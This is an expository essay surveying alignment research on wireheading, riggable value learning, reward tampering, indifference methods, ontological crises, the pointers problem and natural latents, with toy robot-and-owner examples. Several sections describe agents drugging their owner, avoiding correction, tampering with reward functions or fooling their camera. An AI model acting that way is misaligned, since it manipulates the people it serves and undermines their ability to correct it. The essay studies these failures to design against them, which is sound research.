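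In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed a different use for the box. His agent, an observation-utility maximizer, uses the current box to score the predicted outcome of each plan and picks the plan with the highest score. Suppose the box gives 1 for a cup of coffee and 0 for anything else. An agent that predicts the box's future output will prefer a plan to rewire the box so that it gives 100. Dewey's agent scores the same plan with the current box, which gives it 0 because the outcome contains no coffee. Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that so many patches fail to fix the agent that predicts the box's output, while Dewey's agent doesn't need them.

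In a 2017 essay on stable pointers to value, Demski called this the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem arises when nobody can specify the right utility function. Designers who want a robot to serve its owner can't write down her values, so they have to refer to them indirectly, and the robot may be able to change what the reference points to. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a drug that makes people care only about taking it. An observation-utility agent that has correctly located value in people could still be motivated to hand out the drug.

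The robot in a CIRL game works much like an observation-utility agent that is uncertain about its utility function. It scores plans by θ, the parameters of the human's reward function, and treats the human's later actions as evidence about θ. Demski regards CIRL as an answer to one aspect of the hard problem, provided someone first works out how to give a machine goals about the outside world instead of its own sense data, and how to separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

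His essay also describes how an observation-utility agent could face the hard problem again. Suppose an AI's goal is to do whatever an idealized human society would decide on after long deliberation. No such society exists, so the AI has to reason about what the society would decide. Suppose also that the society would simulate the real world to understand it, and that the simulation would contain an exact copy of the AI, which could break out and control the society's decisions. Because the copy makes the same choices as the AI, an AI that takes this into account can, in effect, choose to have the society settle on a goal that is easy to satisfy.

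Having the AI aim at people's starting values doesn't help here, because the society's verdict isn't tied to a particular time. Demski suggests that the AI should ignore any influence its choices have on its estimate of its own goal, and count only their effects on the real world.

The same structure appears in a less exotic case, where an owner comes to like whatever she expects to get and predicts her robot R well. Her values are settled before R acts, but they depend on what sort of robot R is. If R is a robot that always does A, its owner will want A, so R has a reason to be that kind of robot even if it never alters her brain.

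### Learning that the robot can steer

Even without a drug, R can steer what it learns about its goal by choosing whom to ask, when to ask, or whether to ask at all. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates this with an agent that is split evenly between valuing cake and valuing death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. In this example, the agent already knows that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake, bake one and score 1. It therefore doesn't ask, because by staying evenly split it can cause three deaths and score half of three, or 1.5.

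This agent can predict which way its values will move, and Armstrong's first remedy is to forbid that. A Bayesian can't expect future evidence to shift her beliefs in a particular direction, since she would already have shifted them. Armstrong requires the same of values, so whatever the agent does, its expected future probability that a given utility function is correct must equal its present one.

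He then shows that this condition isn't enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one option or one of the other, and will find out which option is easy before it acts. If it asks, a reliable source will tell it that the hard option is right, so it will make one of that option and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will make three of the easy option, for an expected score of 1.5. By symmetry, asking leaves the probability of "cake" at one half on average, so the agent meets the condition but still avoids asking. Armstrong's repaired condition requires the equality to hold given any further fact, such as which option is easy.

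Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn these conditions into a general theory. A learning process is any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions after a history h of actions and observations. The process is unriggable if the reward function that the agent can expect to end up with, averaged over histories, is the same under every policy. It is uninfluenceable if learning the reward function amounts to learning facts about the environment μ that the agent can't change:

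$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here R is a reward function, not the robot. In the project example, the rule "do what she says when asked" is riggable because the robot ends up aiming at A with probability 0.5 if it asks her while she is sober, but with probability 1 if it drugs her first.

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who will adopt the career recommended by whichever parent it asks first. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the parents are sure to agree, the learning process is uninfluenceable, because either parent reveals the same fact. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask.

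If each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because each career has a probability of one half whichever parent the child asks. The child can still influence the result. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career depends on which parent the child asks, so no fact about the world determines it.

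Even this weaker kind of influence can reverse what an agent learns. Suppose a coin toss determines which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent's goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent may choose to swap the goals, so that it will want its own side to lose. Either way, there is a one-half probability that the goal will be for White to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps the goals because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

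A riggable process can make an agent do things that are bad by every reward function it is considering. If asking its mother reduces the child's reward by 1, it still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking its father. Under either reward function alone, giving up that 1 gains nothing. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, and that any riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

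They also trained agents in a small grid. Money lay one square north of the start, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Each turn carried a penalty of 0.1. The standard agent adopted the first answer it heard. The other agent used the answer the mother would have given if the agent had gone straight to her. The researchers also treated that answer as the correct goal.

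| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learned to do | Its reward by the correct goal | The other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", and the agent knows it | Walk to the mother for an answer it could already predict, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", and the agent knows it | Avoid both parents and take the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

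The second row has the closest parallel in the kitchen, where a robot that follows what its owner tells it may avoid a conversation it expects to make its job harder.

The other agent's rule applies a general remedy, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with the example of an envelope. An agent that must maximize the reward function somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the contents itself. The designers can fix this by referring to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing by doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

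The remedy leaves the owner with less flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal beforehand. Designers also have to define "asking" and "parent" for the machine, a problem Armstrong and colleagues leave aside.

### Reward tampering

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyze the same danger with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from the agent's decisions, through the states of the world, to its rewards. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. Such a path shows that the motive is possible, but not that the agent has it.

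Their test case is a grid with rocks, diamonds and a user who wants diamonds. The agent's initial reward function wrongly pays for rocks. A visit to the user corrects it, and the agent can also step on two special tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. Everitt and colleagues compare the best behaviour of five kinds of agent:

| How the agent scores a plan | What it does |
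|---|---|
| By whatever reward function is in force at each later time | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its present function, knowing that its later choices will follow later functions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present function, as though it would keep that function | Makes no effort to avoid the user, gets corrected and collects diamonds |
| By the function the user intends, which it infers from what the user does | Goes to the user as soon as it can, then collects diamonds |
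| By the function the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts that this function rewards diamonds and collects them |

The same analysis can be applied when the owner's values change instead of the reward function. The first agent then drugs her. The second has a reason to stop her from changing her mind. If she wants A today but might want B tomorrow, it expects that it would then do B, which has no value by today's standards, so it may keep her away from anyone who could persuade her. The third agent neither causes such changes nor resists them, because it judges today's plans by today's values and will judge tomorrow's plans by tomorrow's. However, it has no reason to protect her from being drugged by accident, and it will serve her just as readily if she is. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the second and third designs depends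 on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

CIRL belongs in the fourth row. Everitt and colleagues' diagram for this design has no arrow from the agent's actions to the intended reward function, so by definition the agent can't tamper with that function. Critics who say a robot can change its owner's values are saying that this arrow exists. A defender can reply that nothing the robot does changes what its owner wanted at the start, so the diagram is correct if the target is the owner's starting values.

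R can still affect the evidence about those values. Everitt and colleagues prove that its only reason to do so is to make the evidence more informative, given three conditions: the evidence doesn't alter the world, gives R no information about how the world works, and doesn't enter into the reward. R will therefore avoid a drug that makes her answers useless. But it might welcome a truth serum, and they mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. In the project example, asking raises the expected value from 5 to 7, so R will put her through anything that reduces its reward by less than 2. If the reward function leaves out her distress, interrogating her doesn't reduce the reward at all.

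The fourth design also depends heavily on a human model that the designer has to supply. Everitt and colleagues point out that the usual choice, a Boltzmann-rational user, doesn't describe evidence the agent has tampered with, because a corrupted answer need not be rational. The fifth design avoids this difficulty if R can learn how the user updates the reward function and that process works the same way in the imagined world. But it may ignore a real change of mind that wouldn't have happened under the safe policy, such as one that followed a good conversation with R.

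Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the designs in an agent that infers what the user intends but treats changes to the inference method as the third agent treats changes to its reward function. The user could then replace the method if it caused trouble. Their analysis assumes that the action and observation channels are well defined and that the intended task stays fixed. The critics dispute both assumptions for a person in a kitchen.

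An agent can also falsify the inputs to its reward function without changing the function itself. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed, as one remedy, computing the reward from what the agent believes about the world instead of what its camera shows. An agent that remembers taping on the pictures doesn't believe the diamonds are there. For this to work, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

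### Indifference

Indifference methods adjust the reward so that an agent gains nothing by making a particular event more or less likely. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the example of a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. The robot earns 1 for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband. A human checks one guest in a hundred at random, and the robot loses 1 each time the human finds that it got a wristband wrong. The robot gives wristbands to everybody, because that earns it 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to people who look old enough.

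One repair makes the reward for a drink depend on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. The robot then gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands, and it serves only guests whom it believes to be adults. Always checking works as a reference point even though it would score badly as a policy. However, people lose direct control. If a manager takes away a guest's wristband, the robot treats this only as evidence of the guest's age. Another repair rewards the robot only in the cases that the human happens to check. The robot can't influence which cases those are, so it behaves as though a human were always checking.

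Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a corrective payment that lets an agent switch from one reward function to another without wanting or resisting the switch. At the moment of the switch, the agent receives

$$C = V^*(\text{old}) - V(\text{new})$$

The first term is the most it could still have earned under the old function, and the second is what it will earn under the new one.

Suppose the robot has asked the owner and she wants project B, which would earn it 4. If it drugged her and did A, it would earn 10 by her new values and a correction of 4 − 10 = −6, for a total of 4. Drugging her would therefore gain it nothing, and any loss from doing so would make the plan worse than doing B. If she had wanted A and then changed her mind on her own, doing B would earn 4 plus a correction of 6, for a total of 10, so the robot would lose nothing by letting her change.

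But this robot doesn't protect her. If a guest is about to slip the drug into her cup, the robot expects a reward of 4 whether or not it steps in. A robot that aims at her starting values and has already asked what they are will also do B and earn 4 in both cases. Either robot would step in only if the values it already serves include a wish not to be drugged and its reward function records that wish. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the correction isn't stable, because an agent could delete it without gaining or losing expected reward. A slight change to the formula makes it more stable.

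*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives a more general method, which separates the model in which an agent learns from the model in which it plans. The designer edits the planning model until the chosen events no longer affect the agent's score. Such an edit always exists, because the designer can delete every source of utility from the planning model, but the agent would then be indifferent to everything and its goal would have no effect on its actions. The designer therefore has to find an edit that removes the unwanted motive and leaves the agent useful.

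### Reading starting values from a changing brain

If R aims to satisfy its owner's starting values, it has no motive to make her easier to satisfy, at least in cases without copies or accurate predictors. This answers an important part of the objection. If somebody could also copy her values out of her brain on the first day and store them, R could score its plans against the stored values, and the hard problem of wireheading would become the easy one. Nobody can do this, so R has to keep learning about her starting values from a brain that has changed since then.

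Suppose the owner's preference between A and B switches with probability 0.05 each month, with no drug involved. After n months, the probability that she wants what she wanted at the start is (1 + 0.9ⁿ)/2. If R first asks her after nine months, this probability is 0.69. Suppose she says B. By her starting values, the expected value of doing B is 4 × 0.69, or about 2.8, and that of doing A is 10 × 0.31, or about 3.1, so R does A. R would also have done A if she had said A, so from the ninth month onwards her answer makes no difference. R is pursuing its target correctly, but an owner who now wants B can't get it.

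R needed to know how often its owner's preference switches, and watching her from the ninth month onwards may not reveal what happened earlier. Once drugged, she would give the same answers whether she had wanted B until somebody drugged her or had always wanted A. R can distinguish these cases only with evidence from before the dose or a model of what the drug does. A designer who adds this drug to the model still hasn't accounted for flattery, tiredness and the order in which R presents the options, which may also change her answers. R causes some of these during its ordinary work.

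Demski and Garrabrant describe a more promising way to collect the evidence, called decoupled feedback, which Everitt and others proposed in 2017. In ordinary reinforcement learning, feedback about a situation comes from within that situation, so the owner rates being drugged while she is drugged, and she approves. With decoupled feedback, R could ask her while she is sober how she would rate being drugged. It can then learn the right values even if some of the feedback is corrupt. However, the sober owner has to understand what she is rating, and Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a person knows enough to judge everything a more capable machine might do.

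Neither pointer settles which changes R should respect. Wentworth notes that people sometimes drink to lower their inhibitions, which suggests that the sober person wanted the drunk one to make some of the decisions. People also make commitments they later regret, and he asks whether a friendly AI should hold them to these. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change. It finds that each either tends to allow undesirable influence or is too risk-averse, and suggests that there may be no straightforward solution.

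A designer might compromise by having R take the owner's values afresh each morning and aim at those for the day. The owner could then change her mind, and R would not gain on any day by changing it for her. But suppose R's ordinary work has a 1% chance each day of changing an owner's preference from B to A, and nothing changes it back. After 100 days, the probability that an owner who started out wanting B now wants A is 63%, although R never had a reason to bring this about.

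## When human and robot describe the world differently

CIRL gives the human H and the robot R one shared description of the world, but people and machines can differ in their ontology, the set of objects and variables an agent uses to describe the world. A robot might describe a house in terms its owner has never heard of, and the owner might care about things that the robot's description leaves out.

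### Playing CIRL with a toddler

Demski and Garrabrant ask the reader to imagine playing CIRL as the robot, with a toddler as the human. The toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing anything, or she may be pursuing something in an ontology that the helper can see makes no sense. The helper may also notice that it could make her seem to want almost anything by asking the right questions.

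Suppose a child wants the monster under her bed to leave. The helper's states contain no monsters, so no reward parameter θ can reward the monster's departure. The helper could instead reward states in which the space under the bed is empty, but it is already empty. It could reward states in which the child isn't afraid, but a sedative would produce those. Or it could reward states in which she believes the monster has gone, but a convincing lie would produce those.

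Suppose also that she repeats whichever option she heard last. If the helper asks "milk or juice?", she says "juice". A helper that starts with even odds and models her as Boltzmann-rational with β at 2 will be 88% sure that she wants juice. If it had asked "juice or milk?", it would be just as sure that she wants milk.

Demski and Garrabrant think the difficulty is general. A helper has to be more capable than the person it helps, at least in some sense, which seems to imply that the person can't supervise it very well. Parents still help toddlers all the time, but largely by acting on their own idea of what is good for a child, which a CIRL robot isn't supposed to have.

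### Carrying a goal into a better model

An agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a better model of the world and its goal refers to things that the new model doesn't contain. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects in its model, which may not include them at all.

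People mostly avoid this kind of crisis. Demski and Garrabrant point out that everything people value seems to belong to high-level models, the kind that contain tables and chairs, so their values can survive a revolution in physics. The two also want to know what happens to values when the high-level model changes radically, which is closer to the toddler's situation.

One could avoid the problem by defining an agent's goal in terms of its own inputs, as AIXI does, because the inputs stay the same in every model. De Blanc rejects this because a reward signal only stands in for the changes people want in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal. He instead proposes a way to translate the goal from one model to another.

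His method works for models with a finite number of hidden states. In each model, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving between states when the agent takes action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The method looks for a map φ that turns every state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to. To find φ, the method also needs a map ψ in the other direction, and it chooses the pair that minimizes

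$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \varphi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \varphi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi)$$

The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. The first term compares the new model's prediction of what action x will do with a prediction made by translating the new model's state into the old model, predicting the result there, and translating that prediction back. The second term checks that translated states give the right sensor readings. The last two terms run the same tests in the opposite direction.

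De Blanc tried this method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the method matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old inner cells. The right-hand end of the new corridor therefore has a utility of 1 and every other cell has 0, as hoped.

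Other goals translate less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would give that cell a utility of 1 and the new middle cell 0.5, which may or may not be what its designers would have wanted.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. The method also assumes that both models have the same sensors and possible actions. This is reasonable when one agent replaces its own model of the world, but an owner and her robot have different senses and bodies. The method also starts with a utility function that a programmer wrote for a model she understands, whereas the robot would have to infer both the owner's model and her utility function from the owner's behavior.

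### The pointers problem

John Wentworth stated the corresponding problem for a person and a machine in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He assumes an ideally rational person with a causal model of the world and a complete Cartesian boundary, so the problem would remain even if H really were a player outside the world.

The person's model contains observed variables X, such as the light that reaches her eyes. It also contains latent variables Λ, which she doesn't observe and has to infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. She chooses the action a that maximizes

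$$\mathbb{E}_H[\,u(\Lambda) \mid X, \mathrm{do}(a)\,]$$

Here u is her utility function, and the subscript H means that she takes the expectation in her own model. She cares about Λ itself rather than her estimate of it, since she wants other people to be happy and not just to look happy to her. R's model has different variables, so to help her, R needs to know what in its own model, if anything, corresponds to Λ, and what "corresponds" means.

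If R plans with the human's model of the world, it will share her mistakes. If it plans with its own, her utility function may depend on things that R's model doesn't contain. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Making R's model more accurate doesn't help, because the error is in the human's model, which AI designers don't get to choose.

R could try to avoid the problem by showing the human pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one of Wentworth's cases, a genocide is taking place in some of these worlds, but she notices it only when the pictures happen to include news reports of mass graves. R may conclude that she prefers worlds where genocide goes unreported. If R instead asks her to rank its possible actions, she has to predict their effects, and her model of the world may be too crude for that. Someone from a premodern society, for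 example, might have no way to think about genetic engineering.

Watching the human doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann showed how little behaviour reveals about an irrational person's wishes, but even Wentworth's ideal person leaves much unrevealed. She may care about strangers whom none of her choices affect, so her behaviour can't show how much she cares about them. De Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* calls a closely related difficulty the value generalization problem: people care about much more than they can demonstrate, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample.

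### Does the new state count as warm?

Suppose the robot also heats the house. Its model has three states. In m1 the radiators are on, and both the air and the owner's skin are warm. In m2 everything is off, and both are cold. In m3 a new infrared panel warms her skin but leaves the air cold. The owner thinks only in terms of "warm" and "cold". Years of her behaviour show that she counts m1 as warm, which is worth 10 to her, and m2 as cold, which is worth 0. Tonight the robot can bring about m3 at no cost or m1 at a cost of 4.

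Let p be R's probability that m3 counts as warm. Then m3 is worth 10p on average and m1 is worth 10 − 4 = 6, so R chooses m3 whenever p is above 0.6. R has two candidates for her reward function:

| | m1 | m2 | m3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm skin is enough | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The air must be warm | 10 | 0 | 0 |

When she chooses between m1 and m2, both candidates give each of her options the same value. Any human model based on those values therefore predicts the same behaviour under both, so updating by Bayes' rule doesn't change p, even after ten thousand evenings. Two robots can then have the same evidence, reason without error, and still act differently. A robot that started with p at 0.7 will use the panel, and one that started at 0.5 will use the radiators.

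De Blanc's method wouldn't give a value for p here. In the old model, warm air always goes with warm skin, so every mixture of "warm" and "cold" assigns zero probability to cold air with warm skin. The divergence is therefore infinite for every map.

A CIRL robot does have a reason to find out. If p is 0.6, R expects 6 whichever state it chooses. Learning the answer first would give it 10 with probability 0.6 and 6 otherwise, an average of 8.4, so the answer is worth up to 2.4. R could turn on the panel for a few minutes and see whether the owner fetches a jumper. This is a good reply whenever R can undo the new state and the owner can tell what is different about it. Many of the changes that worry the critics don't meet both conditions. The reply also assumes realizability, meaning that one of R's two candidates is true.

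There may also be no correct answer for R to find, however much evidence it has. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Abram Demski separates the problem of missing evidence from what he calls ontology mismatch, which would remain even if R could extract the owner's beliefs and values perfectly. In his example, people talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists believe it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. Suppose people could understand only the first description and an AI had only the second. The AI shouldn't aim to convince people that depression has been cured, but it would also do badly if it used their flawed model.

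The owner may be in a similar position. If she formed her idea of warmth when warm air and warm skin always went together, that idea may not yet apply to m3 at all. R would then have no fact to assign a probability to.

Demski thinks the ghost example poses no problem if a person's beliefs already include how she would react to learning that ghosts don't exist. He sees a serious problem if her ideas of honesty and diligence are based on pleasing her ancestors' ghosts and she wouldn't trust her first reaction to the news. She might keep her values and drop the explanation, drop every value she had explained through ghosts, or keep only some of them, and she would want help thinking it through. A commenter replied that such minds are contrived, because few of a person's values depend on any single variable, and someone who stops believing in ghosts will still protect their family. That seems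 right about ghosts, but it is less reassuring about broad concepts such as happiness or consent, which many values depend on.

A review posted under Wentworth's essay gives a formal answer that treats the person as a learner with a prior over many models instead of one fixed model. Her utility function is defined on a loosely specified basic model, and each detailed hypothesis in her prior includes a map from its states to the basic ones. A detailed state has the same utility as the basic state it maps to. This resembles de Blanc's translation, except that the maps are part of the prior, so changing her mind causes no crisis. R would adopt her utility function and prior, and would outperform her because it has different sensors and actions, including the use of a computer. The review leaves open what such a learner can guarantee when two hypotheses make the same predictions. R is in this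 position with m3 if one hypothesis maps it to "warm" and another to "cold".

### What people labelled a bridge

In the warm and cold example, R had two sensible candidates. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) describes a case in which a bad candidate fits the evidence at least as well as the good one. Suppose people try to teach a machine to build bridges from examples. If it learns to recognize successful bridge-building from camera images, it can meet this criterion by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. People can add negative examples of this trick, but they can't anticipate every trick the system might discover as it keeps learning.

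A better design has two parts. The first learns a model of the physical world and is trained only to predict well. The second learns which states of that model count as building a bridge. The machine should now reject a new trick for the right reason, since playing a video doesn't build a physical bridge. The design also copes with ontological crises, because the machine relearns the second part from the original examples whenever the world model changes.

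But people had to label those examples, and the labelling is also a physical event in the model. The machine can therefore consider the hypothesis that "building a bridge" means being in a situation that people recorded and labelled as bridge-building. This hypothesis fits the labels perfectly, and no negative example can refute it, because people didn't label any negative example as bridge-building.

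If people never make mistakes, the intended meaning fits the labels as well as the other, and the machine's prior decides between the two. If people mislabel 20 examples out of 1,000, the labels are about 2^141 times less probable under the intended meaning, even for a machine that expects exactly 2% of them to be wrong. The machine would then prefer the intended meaning only if its prior favoured it by more than that factor. The same kind of ambiguity arises between the two drinks goals in the log example, "the drink she reached for" and "the drink in the log".

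### Asking about imagined cases

As a remedy, Demski suggests having people judge the machine's hypotheses as well as its examples. For instance, the machine could describe an imaginary world in which nobody evaluates bridges, and ask whether the construction there is bridge-building. People would say yes, which counts against the hypothesis about recorded labels. R could likewise ask the owner whether a room would be warm if its air were cold but a panel warmed her skin.

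This requires the machine to explain its own learned model in terms people understand, which Demski calls a Pandora's box of its own. R can ask about m3 easily because "air", "skin" and "panel" are the owner's words too. If m3 differed from m1 in a way she had no words for, R would need a translation between the two ontologies before it could ask, and that translation is what it was trying to learn.

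The answers are also feedback, so they may not rule out a more elaborate bad hypothesis, such as "whatever people would say about the description". In the discussion of his 2021 essay, Demski argues that feedback on outputs alone can't distinguish a system that has learned the intended concept from one that has learned to model the feedback process.

The Alignment Research Center took up this difficulty in its first technical report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, in December 2021. The report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the AI's internal model may register the theft although the video looks fine. The researchers want to train a "reporter" that reads this model and truthfully answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Their main worry is that the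 reporter will instead give the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Such a reporter would give the same answers as a truthful one on every training question that people can answer correctly. The researchers looked for a training method that would work in the worst case and didn't find one.

A truthful reporter would help with the diamond and with hidden genocides, where R knows something the owner would care about if she knew it. It would help less with m3, because the owner could know every physical fact about the room and still be unsure whether to call it warm.

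### Learning the human's representation

Some researchers try to learn a person's concepts and values together. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, start from the observation that people plan with simplified pictures of their situation, which they call construals. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person plans with the true transition function T. Their observer allows for a simplified one, $\tilde T$, and infers it along with the reward function R from the path ζ that the person takes:

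$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde T)\, P(R, \tilde T)$$

Suppose Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by going through buildings. She doesn't know the buildings are unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer that assumes she knows they are unlocked will infer that she prefers fast food.

Rane and colleagues give a bound on how much a learner can lose by ignoring construals:

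$$\frac{\gamma\, |R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \max_{s,a} \lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde T(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1$$

If γ is 0.9, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a door lets people through in T but not in $\tilde T$, the bound is 180. The values of any two policies in such a world differ by at most 20, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible loss. It shows that ignoring construals could be disastrous, but not how much reward is lost in practice.

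Their simulations address that question in small mazes, where some walkers knew they could pass through certain notches in the walls and others didn't. In the hardest case, a walker who didn't know about the notches preferred the pink goal but could reach it in only one of three mazes. The observer that inferred only rewards was confident that the walker preferred the yellow goal. The joint observer correctly chose pink, as did 70% of 100 human participants. In the other three cases, 98% or 99% of participants were right. Participants' answers correlated more closely with the joint observer's (0.97) than with the rewards-only observer's (0.76), although each correlation rests on only four cases.

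The experiment shows that R can allow for concepts simpler than its own. But the researchers programmed both possible construals into the joint observer, and the walker's mistaken map used the same squares as the true one. A toddler's monster or an ancestor's ghost isn't a simplified version of anything in R's model. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-coded set of construals wouldn't be enough in real settings.

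Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, reviewed over 100 papers on how robots learn to represent tasks. They drop the assumption that H and R see the same state. Each gets different observations and turns them into a representation of what matters for the task. If $g_H(s)$ and $g_R(s)$ are what the human and the robot make of their observations of a state s, the degree of alignment is

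$$-\min_F \sum_s \lVert F^\top g_R(s) - g_H(s) \rVert^2 - \lambda \dim(g_R)$$

F is a linear map from the robot's representation to the human's, so the first term is high when the robot's variables can easily reproduce the human's. The second term penalizes the robot for every extra variable, because it may learn accidental correlations from irrelevant ones. Bobu and colleagues conclude that better structured representations give better alignment but always require more human effort.

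The heating example shows why some of that effort is needed. Suppose R represents a room by two variables, warm air and warm skin, whose values are (1, 1) in m1, (0, 0) in m2 and (0, 1) in m3. The owner's representation is 1 in m1 and 0 in m2. A map that copies the air variable matches the owner's representation in both states, and so does one that copies the skin variable, but the two maps disagree about m3. The penalty on extra variables favors dropping one of them but doesn't determine which. To calculate the degree of alignment over all three states, somebody has to ask the owner about m3.

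Newer methods require less manual work from designers. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) uses people's preferences to align a robot's visual representations with their own, whereas most earlier work relied on hand-picked features or simple states such as positions. But R can learn from preferences only about the cases people compare.

### When translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be sure that its concepts also appear in another agent's model, without knowing what that model looks like. They assume that both agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. They also assume that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once either agent's latent variables are known, a condition they call mediation.

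A latent is "natural" if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that it can be worked out from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately natural. Measuring any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk provide almost no information about a distant one.

Let the owner's latent be $\Lambda^H$ and the robot's $\Lambda^R$. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the owner can be certain that $\Lambda^H$ is a function of $\Lambda^R$, whatever latent the robot uses, if and only if $\Lambda^H$ is natural. The proof is short:

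- Suppose $\Lambda^H$ is natural. Both parts of the world carry full information about it, so this is information that they share. Everything they share passes through $\Lambda^R$, so $\Lambda^R$ determines $\Lambda^H$.
- Suppose the owner has the guarantee. The robot is free to use $X_1$ itself as its latent, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are trivially independent given $X_1$, and it is equally free to use $X_2$. Her latent has to be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

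The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then repeats this. The two majorities almost always agree, and knowing one leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the other. The theorem then guarantees that an agent who thinks only in terms of the coin's bias can work out the majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

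This theorem offers some reassurance about de Blanc's classical agent. If its old physics correctly predicted two separate chunks of gas, and the new physics explains everything the chunks have in common, then the new model's variables determine the temperature at least approximately. The agent can then keep its goal even if the new model doesn't include atoms. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for the happiness of ghosts, because no part of the world provides evidence about it.

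For R to serve the owner's values in an assistance game, her own concepts have to be natural latents, and the designer can't arrange that. The designer could build R to use natural latents, but that would guarantee only that R's concepts are functions of hers, which helps her understand R. Wentworth and Lorell add that agents who want to communicate still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents, which is hard.

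"Warm" is natural on the evenings the owner has had so far. Let $X_1$ be the warmth of the air and $X_2$ the warmth of her skin. In m1 and m2, either one is enough to tell whether the room is warm, and once that is known, neither adds anything. Suppose that one evening in ten is m3 and the rest divide evenly between m1 and m2. If warm skin is enough for "warm", cold air no longer rules it out, and knowing only the air leaves an average uncertainty of 0.38 bits about whether the word applies. If the air has to be warm, knowing only her skin leaves the same uncertainty. Either way, "warm" is no longer natural.

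If m3 happens only one evening in a thousand, the uncertainty is 0.01 bits, and "warm" is almost natural in both senses. But this figure is an average over evenings, and it is low only because m3 is rare. A robot that incurs no penalty for m3 can bring it about every night. The theorem's approximate guarantee covers the mix of situations that both agents predict, so it is weakest for a robot that creates new situations.

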